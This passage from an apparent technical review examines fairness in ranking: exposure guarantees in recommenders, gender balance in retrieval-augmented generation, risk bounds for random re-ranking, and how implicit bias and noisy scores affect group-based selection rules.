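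The film result for single items is weak evidence that fairness does not reduce relevance. The data has 943 users and 1,680 films, so if each user sees one film, at least 737 films get no exposure. The highest minimum exposure that can be guaranteed to every film is therefore zero, and the fairness rule has no effect at any value of γ. The flat curves for the full Amazon and simulated data are better evidence, because those datasets have as many users as items and every item can appear once.

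Longer lists also made the film test stricter. With ten films per user, the system can guarantee each film five slots, which reserves 89% of all the slots. Some of the growing loss of relevance on this dataset therefore comes from the stricter requirement. This doesn't explain the growth on the other two datasets, where full fairness means equal exposure for every item at every list length. The loss also can't keep growing forever, because a list that shows the whole catalogue is the same under every rule.

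These losses are probably larger than those F3R would cause with a few broad groups, because Seputis and colleagues guarantee exposure to every item, while F3R can fill a group's slot with the best of that group's many items. They also measured relevance with the same scores they used to build the lists.

A ranking can lose relevance without reducing sales. When Seputis and colleagues simulated shopping with limited stock, fairer exposure often increased the proportion of stock sold, because fewer products sold out early. Moderate fairness could also raise the total value of sales, but the simulation assumed that less popular products were worth more, which favours that result.

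### Retrieval for language models

Language models often answer questions using documents retrieved by a search system, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The ranking affects which documents the model receives, and therefore which people or sources its answer mentions.

In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) compared four ways of ranking Wikipedia biographies for questions about notable people in various fields. Half of the 4,800 biographies were of women. For each question, the system gave five biographies to GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. Tikoo ran 80 trials of each method.

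| Ranking method | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of citations | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sorting | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Random, favouring higher scores | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure, aiming for half women by count | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Random, with corrections towards half the exposure | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Randomness alone did not help women, because the draws still followed scores that favoured men. Forced exposure more than doubled women's share without reducing utility, but it often put women near the bottom of the list. With logarithmic weights, women in the last two of five places get 28% of the exposure, close to the average Tikoo found. At least one of the forced lists contained no women.

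As it filled the list, the last method adjusted the chances of picking a woman or a man according to how much weighted exposure women had received so far. It nearly achieved equal exposure, but utility fell by about 25 percentage points compared with standard sorting. Forced exposure delivered much less fairness, so this drop does not show that forced exposure is the better method. A fair comparison would adjust both methods until women received the same share of exposure under each.

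Utility here measures only the proportion of people in the answer whom the model correctly cited from the documents, so an answer about minor figures could score 100%. Tikoo attributes the drop to less relevant documents, but the experiment did not measure relevance separately. Women received 63% of the citations, so equal exposure in the retrieved list did not produce equal exposure for readers.

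### The risk to a single list

Average quality can hide large changes in individual lists. In *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers*, Ganguly (2026) studies how much random re-ranking might change the quality of one list. The change depends on where the relevant items start and how far the system moves them.

Suppose a list of 20 results contains one relevant item, and quality is 1 divided by its position. If the system moves that item to another position chosen uniformly at random, quality changes by an average of 0.86 if the item started first and 0.12 if it started tenth. These figures come from the full sum, because Ganguly's simplified formula omits a term and gives slightly lower values.

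For lists with several relevant items, Ganguly measures quality by adding up their logarithmic position weights. The expected change is then roughly limited by

average distance moved × sum of 1/(k × log² k)

where k is each relevant item's original position. Items near the top therefore contribute most of the risk, and small moves are safer than large ones. A programmer should replace k with k + 1, as in the derivation, because the simplified formula divides by zero for an item in first place.

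The limit covers improvements as well as losses, so a high value means quality is unstable, not necessarily that it will fall. Calculating it requires knowing which items are relevant, and Ganguly suggests estimating this from clicks.

Ganguly tested the theory on three re-ranking systems from a 2022 search competition, using 48 queries and 100 lists per query. The first list was in a fixed order, and the systems re-ranked the others partly at random. Ganguly used ten of those lists to estimate how far items usually moved, then used that estimate to predict the changes in the rest. Most small changes stayed within the predicted limit, but large ones often exceeded it. The method therefore works better for estimating normal variation than for ruling out a very bad list.

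An operator could reduce the risk by always filling the first slot greedily. In the running example, group A would then always get the top slot. If group sampling filled the other three, B's expected share of the slots would fall from 50% to 37.5%, or to 30% with logarithmic position weights.

### When choosing within groups raises quality

The measured cost can be too high if the scores underrate one group. Hiring committees face a similar problem. In 2002, the US National Football League adopted the Rooney Rule, which originally required teams to interview at least one minority candidate when hiring a head coach. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) notes that critics warn of poorer selections, while supporters say the rule counteracts bias.

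In *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when reserving a place improves the average quality of the people chosen. In their model, true ability follows the same power law in both groups, so a few people are far better than the rest. A committee, however, divides its estimate of every minority candidate's ability by a factor β.

In the simplest case, a committee fills two interview places and is so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. If candidates' worth follows one typical power law, the second-best majority candidate is worth half as much as the best, on average. If the minority group is a fraction α of the majority's size, its best candidate is worth √α times as much as the best majority candidate.

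With 200 majority and 100 minority applicants, √α is 0.71. Reserving a place for the best minority candidate therefore raises expected quality from 1.5 to 1.71 times the value of the best majority candidate, a gain of 14%. With 20 minority applicants, √α is 0.32, and the rule lowers expected quality by 12%. With 50, the rule leaves expected quality unchanged.

When the bias is less extreme, the reserved place is justified only if the minority group is larger. Under the same power law, Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula gives a gain for groups of equal size only if the committee underrates minority candidates by a factor of at least about 1.85. If the minority group is half as large, the factor must be at least about 2.9.

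Relevance scores usually have a maximum of 1, so a power law may not describe them well. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for qualities with an upper limit, reserving one of two places helps under almost any bias of this kind if the groups are equally large and the pool is big enough. The best candidate in one large group is then probably better than the second-best in the other.

*Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends this work to people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. A single target for women, for example, might do little for women from an ethnic minority if the scores underrate them more than other women.

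Noise is a separate problem, discussed in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020). Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have the same bell-shaped distribution of quality. The model scores items in A exactly, but its errors for B are as large as the real differences between items. An operator wants to select a tenth of all items.

| Method | B's share | Average quality, in standard deviations above the mean |
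|---|---|---|
| Sort by raw score | 69% | 1.39 |
| Take the top tenth of each group | 50% | 1.50 |
| Adjust B's scores for noise, then sort | 31% | 1.53 |

Raw scores give B too many places because upward scoring errors push mediocre items to the top. Choosing within groups helps, but adjusting the scores helps more. An operator who assumed the noisier group was always at a disadvantage would set that group's target too high.

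When scores are calibrated, so that 80% of items scored 0.8 are relevant, greedy selection selects the largest number of relevant items on average, even if the model is less certain about one group. Choosing within groups then reduces that number. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* gives an example in which the top four places contain an average of 3.3 relevant candidates under greedy selection, 3.2 if places are allocated in proportion to group size, and 3.0 under the paper's own rule, which is designed to include an equal fraction of each group's relevant candidates.

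The paper argues that this loss of relevance can be worthwhile. In another example, a college has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The model gives 1,000 majority applicants a 90% chance of being qualified and each of the 2,000 minority applicants a 10% chance. If staff reviewed applicants from the highest chance to the lowest, they would fill the class before reaching any minority applicants, even though about 200 of those applicants are qualified. Reviewing some of them would be fairer, but the staff would find fewer qualified people for the same amount of work.

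True quality therefore improves only if the scores are wrong and the target is close to the right share. In the running example, if B's scores are 0.10 too low, a target of one sixth slightly improves the page, while a target of one half makes it worse. Kleinberg and Raghavan's assumption that both groups have the same true quality is also hard to check, and a shop has no reason to expect it to hold for every group of products.

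F3R provides some of the data needed to check the scores for bias, because group sampling shows users items that the greedy rule would have hidden. After correcting for position, the operator can compare how often users find each group's items relevant with the rate the scores predicted. If B's items have an average score of 0.77 but satisfy 90% of users, the scores are too low. Correcting them would generally improve relevance more than relying on a target to compensate. But if users or employers are biased against the group, their clicks may match the biased scores, and this check will miss the problem.
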